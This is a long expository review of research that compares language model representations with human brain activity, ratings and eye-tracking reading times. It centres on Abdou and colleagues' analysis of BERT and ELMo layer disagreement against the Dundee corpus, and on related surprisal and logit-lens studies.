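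Twenty other people and five chat models (GPT-3.5, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1) rated 766 words from the stories on ten dimensions, including space, animacy and emotion. One regression predicted the speaker's brain activity from the ratings, and a second predicted the listeners' activity from those predictions. Hong and colleagues then subtracted what speech sounds alone could explain.

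The ratings from people and from each model all predicted the listeners' brain activity better than random ratings did. The six sets did not differ significantly on this measure (p = 0.28), but RSA showed differences between them. For each set, Hong and colleagues measured how strongly each of the ten dimensions linked regions of the speaker's brain to regions of the listeners' brains. They then built a matrix of the dissimilarities between dimensions and compared each model's matrix with the one from human ratings. The matrices for GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were all significantly closer to the human matrix than GPT-3.5's was. Animacy differed most from the human pattern. Emotion overlapped least with what human ratings explained, and larger models did no better on it.

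Ten dimensions give only 45 distances, and the matrices come from the models' ratings rather than their internal vectors. The reported trend with model size is also less certain than its p-value suggests. The analysis uses 110 combinations of model and listener as data points, but there are only five models, and their ranking by size relies partly on outside estimates.

### Several models of one brain

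*Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares models trained on the same artificial language with different objectives. Over seven days, 102 adults learned a language with 13 vocabulary items by judging whether phrases and sentences were grammatical and then seeing whether their answers were right. The researchers recorded fMRI on the first day. They also trained small transformers of about 15 million weights each. One learned to predict the next token, another learned to judge grammaticality from correct answers, and a third learned to do both.

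For every voxel, Yang and colleagues took the activity within 10 millimetres and computed a dissimilarity matrix over the phrases and sentences. They then fitted the kind of regression that can separate syntax from sentence length, using one matrix for each of the three models and control matrices for an untrained network, item length, and the block of trials in which each item appeared. The block matrix controls for drift in the scanner's signal, which can make items from the same part of a session look alike.

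The next-token model accounted for the largest share of unique variance, even though people were learning from feedback. It also matched the brain significantly better than the other models in 8 of 12 networks. Yang and colleagues express the shares relative to the variance the models explain together, so the shares do not show how close any model came to a noise ceiling.

They then trained ten copies of each single-task model from different random weights. All ten next-token models had a significant match somewhere in the brain, compared with four of the ten judgment models. None of the ten models that learned to judge grammaticality from rewards had one, even though their best accuracy averaged 96%, so learning the task was not enough to produce a brain-like geometry.

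Most of the next-token model's advantage may come from its training goal, but it was also trained only on grammatical sentences, while the judgment model's training data included ungrammatical ones. A control with twice as many grammatical sentences gave the same result, which rules out training set size as the explanation, but not the difference in content.

The model closest to the brain was not the most useful for predicting how well people learned. Predictions from early behaviour alone correlated at 0.27 with scores on new sentences on the seventh day. Adding brain activity linked to the judgment model raised the correlation to 0.43, while adding activity linked to the next-token model did not significantly improve it.

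### Ratings by people and chat models

RSA can also compare human and model judgments without brain recordings. In *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models*, Bollepally, Yamauchi and colleagues (2026) used ratings to study idioms, sarcasm, slang and other kinds of language. They wrote or collected 240 sentences, half of them altered so that the idiom, joke or other feature no longer worked ("bite the bullet" became "eat the bullet"). They paired each sentence with 40 questions, such as whether it was sarcastic, answered on a scale from 1 to 10. The 211 students each rated about 32 sentences, so each sentence had roughly 28 raters. Four chat models rated all 240 sentences.

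For a surface comparison, Bollepally and colleagues averaged the ratings within each sentence category and correlated people's averages with the models' across the 40 questions. For RSA, they treated each sentence's 40 ratings as a vector and compared the Euclidean distances between sentences in people and models. The table gives the overall scores with the students' instructions and with a stricter prompt that also asked for a one-sentence reason.

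| Model | Surface, same instructions | Surface, stricter prompt | RSA, same instructions | RSA, stricter prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.19 |

Bollepally and colleagues interpret the mostly lower RSA scores as a sign that similar answers can come from different representations. The lower scores alone are weak evidence for this. The surface scores average over many sentences, which removes noise that remains in the distances between individual sentences. The vectors also consist of answers to questions, so they show how a model's judgments are organised, not how its layers represent the sentences.

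A human baseline helps because it contains the same kind of noise. Bollepally and colleagues split the raters at random into two halves and compared the halves' matrices. They report RSA scores of 0.95 to 1.00 in one place and 0.75 to 0.85 in another. The change of prompt can't explain the difference, since it affected only the models. Most of the models' scores fall below both ranges, but it is uncertain how far below.

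A model could exceed the split-half score that Bollepally and colleagues call an upper bound, because the model is compared with the average over everyone, which is less noisy than the average over either half. If the halves correlate at 0.80 and their noise is independent, a perfect model could reach about 0.94.

They also compared Gemma models with 9, 27 and 31 billion weights and found no consistent improvement with size. The 31-billion model scored higher than the 27-billion one on slang (0.69 against 0.43), but scores for emotional sentences ranged from 0.70 down to 0.31 across the three models. The models belong to three generations with different training, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of size.

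## The eye-tracking study of layer disagreement and reading time

The brain studies compared a dissimilarity matrix from an encoder with one from people. In 2019, Abdou and colleagues instead used RSA to compare encoder layers with each other, kept one number per sentence from each comparison, and correlated those numbers with the time people spent reading the sentences.

Abdou and colleagues hypothesised that the sentences people find hardest are those whose similarity to other sentences changes most between layers. Rare words, ambiguous words and multiple embedded clauses slow readers down. Sentences with these features are also uncommon in the text that encoders learn from, so lower and higher layers might encode quite different information about them. The researchers also expected the similarities of these sentences to differ most between encoders, because BERT and ELMo might emphasise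 different aspects of a complicated sentence.

The study describes a sentence whose similarities to other sentences shift between layers as having a degraded representation. The experiment does not test this interpretation. A sentence's neighbours could also change because a higher layer has resolved an ambiguity that a lower one left open, which would be an improvement.

### The Dundee corpus

The reading times come from the English part of the Dundee corpus, a 2003 collection of eye-tracking data. Demberg and Keller describe how it was made in *Data from Eye-tracking Corpora as Evidence for Theories of Syntactic Processing Complexity*. Ten native speakers each read 20 texts from *The Independent*, a British newspaper, and answered comprehension questions after each one. The texts appeared five lines at a time, and a tracker recorded the position of the right eye every millisecond, to within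 a quarter of a character. The corpus has 51,502 words in 2,368 sentences, about 22 per sentence.

Most reading experiments use sentences researchers wrote for the purpose. Demberg and Keller point out that such experiments repeat a narrow range of structures, often without context, so participants may develop strategies they would not use in normal reading. A corpus of newspaper text avoids these problems, but its sentences are not matched for length, vocabulary or syntax.

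Abdou and colleagues used total fixation duration and first-pass duration, averaged over the ten readers and then over the words in each sentence. They do not say how they treated skipped words, which are very common. Demberg and Keller removed words at the edges of lines, words before punctuation and stretches with no fixations, which left 385,467 readings of individual words. Readers looked at the word on the first pass in only 52% of these readings.

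If three readers spend 200, 0 and 250 milliseconds on a word, its average reading time is 150 milliseconds when the skip counts as zero and 225 when it counts as missing. When skips count as zero, a sentence's reading time depends on how many words people skip as well as on how long they look at the others.

### From distances to one value per sentence

The analysis has three steps. The first follows ordinary RSA as far as building a matrix for each system. Each layer of BERT-large and ELMo gets a 2,368 × 2,368 matrix, computed with mean pooling and correlation distance.

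In the second step, they compared two layers one row at a time. A sentence's row contains its distances to the 2,367 other sentences. They correlated each sentence's row in one layer with its row in the other to get its row agreement, and defined layer disagreement as one minus row agreement.

The correlation coefficient was Kendall's tau-a, computed over about 2.8 million pairs of distances in each row. If the two layers order 80% of the pairs the same way and 20% the opposite way, row agreement is 0.60 and layer disagreement is 0.40.

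The matrices X and Y from the earlier worked example can serve as two layers. With four sentences, each row has three distances and therefore three comparisons.

| Sentence | Distances in X | Distances in Y | Row agreement | Layer disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | b 0.1, c 0.6, d 0.7 | b 0.2, c 0.5, d 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
| b | a 0.1, c 0.5, d 0.8 | a 0.2, c 0.6, d 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| c | a 0.6, b 0.5, d 0.2 | a 0.5, b 0.6, d 0.1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
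| d | a 0.7, b 0.8, c 0.2 | a 0.7, b 0.8, c 0.1 | 1 | 0 |

For sentences a, b and d, both layers rank the other three sentences in the same order. For c, both layers rank d closest, but X ranks b second and Y ranks a second. Two of the three pairwise comparisons match and one is reversed, so the row agreement for c is (2 − 1)/3.

The overall tau-a of 0.733 includes comparisons that row agreement leaves out. X and Y order two comparisons in opposite ways. One is between ac and bc, which both involve c and so belong to c's row. The other is between ab and cd, which have no sentence in common, so it belongs to no row and does not affect row agreement.

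Because row agreement depends only on the order of distances within a row, a sentence can move away from all the others and still have a row agreement of 1, as long as the others stay in the same order from nearest to farthest. Small changes in distance can also produce a low value. If a sentence's distances to three others are 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 in one layer and 0.52, 0.51 and 0.50 in the next, its row agreement is −1, although no distance has changed by more than 0.02. If the distances start at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, changing each by 0.1 up or down leaves row agreement at 1. Sentences that are about equally far from all the others are therefore more likely to have low row agreement.

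In the third step, Abdou and colleagues calculated Spearman's coefficient between the 2,368 row agreements and the corresponding reading times. Suppose people spend 210, 230, 300 and 215 milliseconds per word on sentences a, b, c and d. The slowest sentence, c, also has the lowest row agreement, and the coefficient is −0.77. The hypothesis predicts a negative value, since harder sentences should have lower agreement between layers.

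### What the eye-tracking data contribute

The eye-tracking data are used only in the third step, as one number per sentence. Abdou and colleagues did not build a dissimilarity matrix from them, so their results do not show whether sentences with similar reading times also have similar vectors. The study uses RSA only to compare layers with each other, and relates the results to the eye-tracking data with an ordinary correlation.

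The direct alternative would be to fill a matrix with differences in reading time and correlate it with a layer's matrix. *Decoding spatiotemporal features of emotional body language in social interactions* builds a matrix this way from ratings. Thirty-one people each rated how positive or negative 48 stimuli were, and the absolute difference between two stimuli's ratings was their dissimilarity. Nili and colleagues also list reaction times among the behavioural measures that can fill a matrix, but they mean the time people take to tell two objects apart, so each time already describes a pair of objects.

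In the four-sentence example, reading times differ by 20 milliseconds for ab, 90 for ac, 5 for ad, 70 for bc, 15 for bd and 85 for cd. Spearman's coefficient between these differences and the distances is −0.43 for layer X and −0.66 for layer Y. Sentences a and d, for instance, have almost the same reading time but are far apart in both layers. So the data fit Abdou and colleagues' hypothesis, with a correlation of −0.77, even though neither layer's geometry resembles the pattern of reading times.

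The direct test would probably give low scores for BERT too, because reading times differ along only one dimension, whereas distances between BERT's vectors also reflect topic, vocabulary and much else. But the direct test would produce a matrix for each of the ten readers, which is enough to estimate a noise ceiling. *Do VLMs Align Better with Humans than LLMs Do during Natural Reading?* (2026) also separates the two comparisons. It uses RSA to compare models with each other, then tests whether their attention predicts how often readers look back.

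### The correlations with reading time

Abdou and colleagues report results for three pairs of an ELMo layer and a BERT layer, and for the three pairs of BERT layers with the strongest correlations. They also correlated the reading times with three linguistic features of the sentences. In the table, the layer figures use row agreement, so a negative value means the layers agree less on sentences that take longer to read.

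| Measure | Total fixation duration | First-pass duration |
|---|---|---|
| BERT layers 11 and 12 | −0.88 | −0.87 |
| BERT layers 12 and 13 | −0.87 | −0.85 |
| BERT layers 10 and 21 | −0.87 | −0.86 |
| ELMo layer 1 and BERT layer 22 | −0.46 | −0.46 |
| ELMo layer 2 and BERT layer 23 | −0.66 | −0.67 |
| ELMo layer 3 and BERT layer 24 | −0.22 | −0.23 |
| Average log word frequency | −0.20 | −0.19 |
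| Average number of senses per word | −0.007 | −0.004 |
| Yngve score | 0.66 | 0.66 |

All the correlations except those for word senses are significant at p < 0.0001 after correction for multiple tests. With 2,368 sentences, a coefficient of about 0.1 would pass that threshold, so the size of the correlations matters more than their significance.

The correlations for the three BERT pairs are very strong. Row agreement between layers 11 and 12 tracks reading time more closely than any of the linguistic features, although neither encoder was trained on eye-tracking data. Abdou and colleagues emphasise that this lack of training distinguishes the encoders from models built to predict reading behaviour. They attribute the correspondence to the encoders' training task but did not test an untrained network.

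Picking the best three of 276 layer pairs should inflate the correlation only slightly, because the sampling error of a correlation this strong is about 0.005 with so many sentences. Abdou and colleagues describe the correlation with fixation time as strong for every pair of BERT layers, although the best three may not be typical.

The coefficients do not show how much the difficult sentences shift between layers, because Spearman's coefficient uses only the order of the row agreements, whose values Abdou and colleagues do not report. Row agreement between neighbouring layers could fall from 0.95 for the easiest sentences to 0.90 for the hardest and still correlate at −0.88 with reading time. BERT's layers would then agree closely even on the sentences that people find hardest.

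The evidence that ELMo and BERT disagree most on difficult sentences is weaker. For the last layers of the two encoders, the correlation is only −0.22, about the same as for word frequency. The three pairs are also a small part of the 72 possible combinations. Because both layers change from one pair to the next, the table cannot show whether the higher figure for the second pair comes from ELMo's second layer or from BERT's 23rd.

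The two reading measures give almost identical results. Demberg and Keller explain that researchers usually take first-pass duration to reflect early processing, such as recognising a word, and total reading time to also reflect integrating the word into the text. The similar results suggest that the correlation does not depend on rereading, but averages over whole sentences may be too coarse to separate the two stages.

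### Word frequency, word senses and syntax

Abdou and colleagues chose the three linguistic features because earlier studies had linked them to reading difficulty. They took word frequencies from the British National Corpus, a collection of about 100 million words, and the number of senses per word from WordNet, a database of word meanings. They describe the correlations of frequency with reading time and with layer disagreement as moderate, though −0.20 is weak by most standards. The number of senses had almost no correlation with either measure.

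Frequency and ambiguity may still have a substantial effect on reading despite these results. In Demberg and Keller's analysis of individual words in the same corpus, readers spent less time on frequent words. Each extra letter also added about 15 milliseconds to first-pass duration, but Abdou and colleagues did not test word length. An average over 22 words hides much of the variation between words, because most sentences mix common and rare ones. Counting senses is also a crude measure of ambiguity, since "bank" has the same number of senses in "the river bank" as in a sentence that leaves its meaning open.

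The Yngve score correlates much more strongly with reading time. It measures syntactic complexity and comes from a 1960 paper by the linguist Victor Yngve. He proposed that someone producing a sentence from left to right must remember which parts are still to come. To calculate the score, one numbers the branches below each point in the syntax tree from right to left, starting at 0. A word's depth is the sum of the numbers on the path from the top of the tree to that word. The sentence's score is the average depth of its words, although some researchers use the total or the maximum instead.

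In "The dog barked", the tree first splits into a noun phrase (branch 1) and a verb phrase (branch 0). The noun phrase then splits into "the" (branch 1) and "dog" (branch 0). Adding the branch numbers on the path to each word gives depths of 2 for "the", 1 for "dog" and 0 for "barked", with an average of 1. The depth of "the" is 2 because two parts are still to come after it, a noun and a verb phrase.

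Sentences score higher when they delay the main verb. "The dog the cat chased barked" has depths of 3, 2, 3, 2, 1 and 0, which average 1.83. "The cat chased the dog that barked" has depths of 2, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1 and 0, which average 1.14. Both describe the same events, but only the first interrupts its main clause with another clause.

Abdou and colleagues do not say which trees they used or how they combined the depths of the words. The choice of trees matters because automatic parsers make mistakes, particularly on complicated sentences. *A hand-corrected syntactic annotation of the Dundee eye-tracking corpus*, by Shain, van Schijndel and Schuler, provides trees that remove this source of error.

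The correlation of 0.66 also has no controls for other features of the sentences. Demberg and Keller controlled for word length, frequency and other factors when they tested another measure of syntactic difficulty, integration cost, which rises with the distance between a word and the earlier words it connects to. Over all the words in the corpus, first-pass durations were about 2 milliseconds shorter per unit of integration cost, although higher values should mean longer reading times. Integration cost did predict the reading times of nouns and verbs, which are the words the underlying theory covers. The two analyses do not contradict each other, because they differ in both the measure and the level of detail, but the strong link between syntax and reading time in the sentence averages may depend partly on other features that vary with syntax.

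### A reversed sign

Layer disagreement correlates positively with total fixation time. Abdou and colleagues mistakenly call this correlation negative in their discussion, where they also report a positive correlation between disagreement and Yngve scores. Their table is headed "Layer Disagreement", but its figures are for row agreement, so the correlation of −0.88 with fixation time becomes +0.88 for disagreement.

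The other correlations confirm the correction. If r₁₂, r₁₃ and r₂₃ are the correlations among three lists, r₁₂ must lie within

r₁₃ × r₂₃ ± √((1 − r₁₃²)(1 − r₂₃²))

This also applies to Spearman's coefficient, because it is a Pearson coefficient of ranks. Fixation time correlates at 0.66 with Yngve scores. If disagreement between layers 11 and 12 correlated at −0.88 with fixation time, its correlation with Yngve scores would have to be between −0.94 and −0.22. With +0.88, the range is 0.22 to 0.94, which fits the positive correlation Abdou and colleagues report. Their statement that the layers disagree most on the hardest sentences is therefore consistent with the table.

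### Which layers follow syntax most closely

Abdou and colleagues also asked where in BERT the disagreement between layers is most closely related to syntactic complexity. They correlated disagreement with Yngve scores for every pair of layers and sorted the correlations into four groups.

| Group | Layers compared | Mean correlation | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Both between 1 and 8 | 0.65 | 0.08 |
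| Middle | Both between 9 and 16 | 0.84 | 0.03 |
| High | Both between 17 and 24 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| Out | More than seven layers apart | 0.80 | 0.05 |

They compared the groups with an analysis of variance, which divides the variation between group means by the variation within groups. This ratio, F, was 78.47 (p < 0.0001), far larger than chance would produce if the correlations were independent. But each layer takes part in 23 pairs and all the correlations use the same sentences, so the correlations are not independent and the p-value is too low. They also tested whether adjacent layers differ from more distant ones and found no significant effect.

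Abdou and colleagues treat the result as modest support for earlier findings that the middle layers of language models encode the most syntax, and suggest that those layers may therefore be more sensitive to syntactic complexity. The support is indeed modest, because the main contrast is between the low group and the other groups. The published means and standard deviations imply that the low group accounts for over 80% of the variation between groups. The middle group leads the high group by only 0.04, and the paper reports no separate test of that difference. A layer could also show a stronger correlation between disagreement and complexity without encoding more syntax, because the correlation depends on which sentences change position between layers, not on what information the layers contain.

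It is unclear whether the low group is nearer BERT's input or its output. In the text, Abdou and colleagues call ELMo's lowest layer E1 and describe the pairs ending in BERT's layer 24 as the final layers, so the layers are numbered from the input. But in the caption to their figure of all the layer pairs, they call layer 1 the topmost and layer 24 the lowest. This may describe only the order of the rows in the figure, but if it describes the network, the low group is the eight layers nearest the output.

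Reversing the numbers swaps layer 9 with layer 16 and layer 12 with layer 13, so the middle group contains the same layers. The pair of layers 12 and 13, one of the three with the strongest correlations, also stays the same. Only claims about the low and high groups and the other individual pairs depend on the numbering. Both this inconsistency and the reversed sign are in the preprint of 5 September 2019. Abdou and colleagues published the paper that November in the proceedings of EMNLP-IJCNLP, an NLP conference.

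The pattern across layers was very similar for fixation time, and Abdou and colleagues conclude that layer disagreement, syntactic complexity and fixation time are all related to one another. The correlations allow a rough estimate of how much of the link between disagreement and fixation time runs through syntax. If disagreement between layers 11 and 12 correlates with Yngve scores at 0.84, the average for the middle group, its partial correlation with fixation time, controlling for Yngve scores, is

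(0.88 − 0.84 × 0.66) / √((1 − 0.84²)(1 − 0.66²)) = 0.80

The correlation falls only from 0.88 to 0.80, so syntactic complexity, at least as the Yngve score measures it, cannot explain most of the link between layer disagreement and reading time.

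## What the eye-tracking correlation shows about language models

Abdou and colleagues suggest that the same factors may make a sentence slow to read and make BERT's layers disagree about it. Of the three linguistic factors they measured, only syntactic complexity correlates strongly with reading time, and it leaves most of the link between disagreement and reading time unexplained. Something else probably contributes, and the most obvious candidate is the number of words in the sentence, which they did not test.

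### Sentence length as a rival explanation

Sentences in the Dundee corpus range from 1 to 87 words (Hollenstein, Pirovano and colleagues, 2021, *Multilingual Language Models Predict Human Reading Behavior*). This variation in length could affect the syntax scores, the encoder's vectors and the reading times all at once.

Long sentences have more room for embedded clauses and delayed verbs, so they tend to have higher Yngve scores. Sentence length and Yngve score would be even more closely linked if Abdou and colleagues summed the word depths instead of averaging them.

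Sentence length affects the vectors through mean pooling. If word vectors vary independently around the corpus average, the mean of n of them typically lies at a distance from that average proportional to 1/√n, so a 36-word sentence is about half as far from the average as a 9-word sentence. The longer sentence's distances to other sentences vary less, so small changes between layers can reorder them and lower row agreement.

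There is also an opposite effect. For a sentence very close to the average, the order of the others depends mostly on how far each is from the average. If those distances stay the same from layer to layer, row agreement rises. Pooling could therefore raise or lower the correlation. The length explanation requires the first effect to be stronger, and Abdou and colleagues' results do not show whether it is.

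Abdou and colleagues divided each sentence's total reading time by its length, so the results should not depend directly on length. But their correlations raise some doubt about whether the division removed that dependence. For single words, frequency predicts reading time fairly well. In *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, Michaelov and Levy (2026) found that on most reading measures frequency did about as well as the probability of a word given the previous one, and better than probabilities based on longer contexts. One would expect the average time per word to follow frequency too, since averaging over a sentence shrinks the spread of both measures but need not weaken the correlation between them. Yet in Abdou and colleagues' data, reading time correlates at only −0.20 with frequency, compared with 0.66 with Yngve scores.

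One would expect this pattern if the reading times still depended on sentence length, because a total grows with every extra word, common or rare. The nearly identical results for first-pass and total fixation duration would also fit. This is an inference from the correlations and not evidence of a mistake, since readers may instead slow down throughout complicated sentences.

Length could explain the entire correlation of 0.88 between layer disagreement and reading time only if it correlated very strongly with both. If it correlated at 0.80 with each, the partial correlation controlling for length would still be 0.67. At 0.90 the partial correlation would be 0.37, and it would reach zero only at about 0.94. A correlation of 0.94 between length and reading time would be surprising if reading time is a true time per word, but not if it is a total.

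Length alone can't account for all the published correlations, however. If a single cause produced the correlations among disagreement, reading time and Yngve scores, each would be the product of that cause's correlations with the two measures. The square of its correlation with disagreement would then be

0.88 × 0.84 / 0.66 = 1.12

which is impossible, because no correlation exceeds 1. The 0.84 is the average for BERT's middle layers, not the figure for layers 11 and 12, but it would have to fall to 0.75 for a single cause to fit. Disagreement therefore seems to depend on at least two things, which could be length and some aspect of syntax.

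The comparisons between ELMo and BERT are also evidence that the correlation with reading time is not purely a mechanical effect of pooling. They all use mean pooling on the same sentences, yet their correlations range from −0.22 to −0.67.

### What BERT knows that readers do not

BERT's vector for a word reflects the words that come after it, which people have not yet read when they first look at that word. Shankar, von der Malsburg and Padó (2026) point out in *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* that using later words would have undermined their own test, which predicts where listeners look in a picture before they hear an object's name. Their text encoder uses only the words up to the current one.

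The mismatch matters less for averages over whole sentences, because the reader eventually reaches the end too. But it means layer disagreement cannot describe how a person's understanding develops from word to word.

Row agreement also depends on the other 2,367 sentences in the corpus. Adding a thousand recipes to the newspaper articles could change a sentence's row agreement in BERT, but not how long people had spent reading it.

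The three pairs of BERT layers with the strongest correlations do not confirm the result independently, because two of the pairs include layer 12 and all three use the same sentences and the same ten readers.

### The missing tests

The simplest test, which needs no new data, is a partial correlation between layer disagreement and reading time that controls for the number of words. Adding average word length and frequency as controls would show whether the correlation remains after accounting for the basic features that slow readers down.

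A partial correlation assumes that length has a roughly linear effect, at least on the ranks. Matching sentences by length avoids this assumption. For example, a researcher could rebuild the dissimilarity matrices using only sentences of 20 to 24 words. Selecting sentences after calculating row agreement would not be enough, because each row would still contain distances to sentences of every length.

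An untrained baseline would test Abdou and colleagues' claim that the correspondence emerges from the encoders' training task. If a BERT with random weights also produced a correlation near 0.88, the cause would have to be the input, the network's design or the pooling. Another control could give the trained BERT strings of random words matched in length to the original sentences. These strings have no syntax, so any correlation with the original reading times would suggest an effect of sentence length.

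No replication of the study seems to have been published, on the Dundee corpus or any other. Later research on reading has mostly used a different measure, surprisal, and a new test should include it too.

### Surprisal and model size

The surprisal of a word is the negative logarithm of its probability in context:

surprisal = −log p(word | preceding words)

According to surprisal theory, readers constantly predict what comes next, and a word takes more effort to read the less they expect it. A word's surprisal is the negative base-2 logarithm of its probability given the words before it, so a word with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/64 has a surprisal of 6 bits. Models that generate text supply these probabilities directly, but BERT does not, because it also uses the words that follow.

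Surprisal gives a value for every word, without reference to other sentences. Researchers could average it over a sentence and compare it directly with layer disagreement as a predictor of reading time. If disagreement still correlated with reading time after controlling for average surprisal and sentence length, it would carry information about reading difficulty that word predictability does not.

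Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, found that models that predict text better have surprisal values further from readers' expectations. They tested 17 models from the GPT-2, GPT-Neo and OPT families, with 124 million to 66 billion weights, against two sets of reading times. One set came from 181 people who read ten stories, pressing a button to see each new word. The other came from the Dundee eye-tracking corpus, for which they used the go-past duration. This is the time from the first look at a word until the eyes move beyond it, including any time spent looking back.

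For each set, they fitted a regression that predicted reading times from features such as word length and position in the sentence, then added a model's surprisal and measured how much the fit improved. In every model family and on both sets, the smallest model's surprisal improved the fit most, and the improvement shrank with each larger model. This trend was significant in all six combinations of family and set except GPT-2 on the stories (p = 0.07).

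The regressions' errors suggest why. With larger models, the predicted reading times were too short for nouns and adjectives, and especially for names. A model trained on text that contains a politician's full name thousands of times can easily predict the surname, while many readers cannot. To compensate, the regressions predicted times that were too long for function words such as conjunctions. Oh and Schuler attribute these errors to the larger models' tendency to memorise sequences from their training text.

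An earlier study suggested that, beyond a certain point, the amount of training text affected a model's fit to human reading times less than the number of weights did. But its follow-up, *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best* (Oh, 2023), compared models at different stages of training and found that most models of contemporary size fit reading times best after about two billion tokens. Further training made the fit worse. The paper concludes that the huge amount of training data is mainly responsible for the larger models' poor fit.

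These results complicate Abdou and colleagues' explanation that similarities to human reading emerge naturally from learning to predict language, because getting better at prediction can also make a model less like a human reader. Surprisal and layer disagreement measure different things, so disagreement might not change in the same way. Repeating the 2019 analysis at several stages of training would show whether it does.

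### Simple word statistics

Michaelov and Levy propose that reading times depend on simple statistics of short word sequences, called n-grams. A unigram statistic is the frequency of a single word, a bigram statistic is the probability of a word given the one before it, and a trigram statistic uses the two words before it. Language models tend to learn these statistics early in training and later rely on them less, which could explain why their fit to reading times peaks early.

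Their argument rests partly on timing. Readers typically spend less than 250 milliseconds on a word during the first pass, and the brain must start preparing the next eye movement well before the eyes leave the word. Michaelov and Levy estimate that this preparation begins no more than 450 milliseconds after the reader first looked at the previous word. The brain is then still retrieving the previous word's meaning, so it has little time to combine that meaning with the rest of the sentence before the eyes move on.

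To test the idea, they used eye-tracking data from 470 people who read 55 short passages, and calculated n-gram surprisal from six large collections of text. Unigram and bigram surprisal generally correlated most with reading time, and the correlation weakened with each longer n-gram. They then followed ten Pythia models, with 14 million to 12 billion weights, through training. In almost every case, a model's surprisal correlated most with reading time at the point in training when it most resembled n-gram surprisal.

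This evidence is correlational, and many other properties of a model change during training. Michaelov and Levy also limit their claim to natural texts, whose writers usually try to be clear. They accept that connections between distant words affect reading, as experiments with deliberately difficult sentences have shown.

### Predictions from inner layers

Most surprisal studies use a model's final output, which leaves open whether its inner layers are closer to human reading. Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, using the logit lens. A model normally computes its prediction by multiplying the last layer's vector by a table with one column per token in its vocabulary, then converting the scores into probabilities. The logit lens applies the same two steps to a vector from an inner layer, skipping the layers above, to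 show what the model would predict if it stopped at that layer.

Kuribayashi and colleagues tested 21 models from the GPT-2, OPT and Pythia families on 15 sets of human data. Their regressions controlled for the current word's length and frequency. They also controlled for the length, frequency and surprisal of the two previous words, because difficulty with one word can slow the reading of the next. The table gives the improvement in log-likelihood from adding the current word's surprisal, multiplied by 1,000 and averaged over the models. Log-likelihood measures how probable the observed times are under the regression, so higher values mean a better fit.

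| Human data | First fifth of layers | Second fifth | Third fifth | Fourth fifth | Last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dundee, first-pass duration | 16.49 | 17.75 | 17.41 | 15.13 | 10.44 |
| Stories, button-press reading | 23.59 | 23.75 | 21.16 | 13.37 | 7.11 |
| Stories, maze task | 1.63 | 4.26 | 8.22 | 18.19 | 31.81 |

In the maze task, people build a text by repeatedly choosing which of two words can come next. The last two rows use the same stories, so differences in the text cannot explain why early layers fit one task and late layers fit the other. Kuribayashi and colleagues suggest that the maze task requires people to use more of the context. The link between fast measures and early layers also held when they analyzed only words at the end of a sentence or clause. The link was not clear for some other measures, such as the time spent on a word during a second visit.

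Using each model's best layer instead of its last also removed most of the larger models' disadvantage. They then fit the human data at least as well as smaller models, except on the maze task with the stories, where they still did worse. This comparison favours large models somewhat, because a model with 64 layers has more chances of a good fit than a model with 6. Kuribayashi and colleagues partly answer this objection by counting how many layers of the larger models beat the best last-layer result in the same family. Typically about 80% did, so the result does not usually depend on one lucky layer. On the Dundee corpus, however, no layer of the one-billion-weight Pythia beat that result.

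The finding holds less generally outside English. In tests of multilingual models on 13 languages, an earlier layer did better than the last in 55 of 66 cases, but larger models still did worse in several languages.

The title's claim that large models are "human-like internally" may be too strong. Kuribayashi and colleagues also found that early-layer surprisal is closer to bigram surprisal, while late-layer surprisal is closer to the predictions of the best model they tested. Early layers may therefore fit reading times because they make simple predictions, as Michaelov and Levy's account suggests, and not because they process sentences as people do. *Reader Proficiency Shapes Layer-wise Surprisal Profiles* (2026) describes a follow-up by Kuribayashi and colleagues in which shallow layers again fit natural reading better, but deeper layers better captured the difficulty of syntactically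 challenging constructions.

The logit lens can locate the layer at which a model's predictions come closest to readers' expectations. RSA cannot, because it uses only how a layer arranges sentences, not what the model would predict from that layer. However, the logit lens would miss large differences in how two layers arrange sentences if both layers predict the same words.

### Predicting eye movements from vectors

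Hollenstein and colleagues predicted eye movements directly from encoders' vectors. They added a linear output layer to several versions of BERT and XLM, a related family of encoders, and trained the whole network on eye-tracking data in English, Dutch, German and Russian. For each word, the network predicted eight measures, including first-pass duration, total reading time and the share of readers who looked at the word.

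They rescaled every measure to run from 0 to 100 and reported accuracy as 100 minus the average error. English BERT reached 92.6 on the Dundee corpus, and the best version of XLM reached 93.0. These scores make the predictions look better than they were. If the longest reading time in a dataset is 1,500 milliseconds, an error of 100 milliseconds lowers the score by only about 7 points, even though it may be half the time a reader spends on a typical word. It is more informative to compare the trained networks with a baseline that always predicts the average. They did better than this baseline, and they learned that readers are more likely to look at long words.

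Without training on eye movements, accuracy in English was only 75 to 78, and the encoders did no better than the average on the individual measures. The new output layer would have had random weights, so its predictions would have been poor whatever the encoder's vectors contained. The result is therefore compatible with Abdou and colleagues' finding that an encoder's geometry correlates with reading time without such training. A fairer test would keep the encoder fixed and train only the output layer, as in a linear probe.

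*Probing for Reading Times* (2026) takes this approach with two text-generating models, GPT-2 and the multilingual mGPT. For measures of early reading, the vectors predicted best in the early layers, whereas surprisal from the logit lens predicted best in later ones. According to the paper, part of this contrast could come from the methods. A regression can use any information a vector encodes linearly, while the logit lens extracts only the model's prediction.

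The layer that appears most human-like also depends on the type of model. *OASST-ETC Dataset* (2025) reports correlations between model layers and the eye movements of people reading chatbot responses. The correlation was highest in the first layer for encoders, but in the middle and upper layers for most text-generating models.

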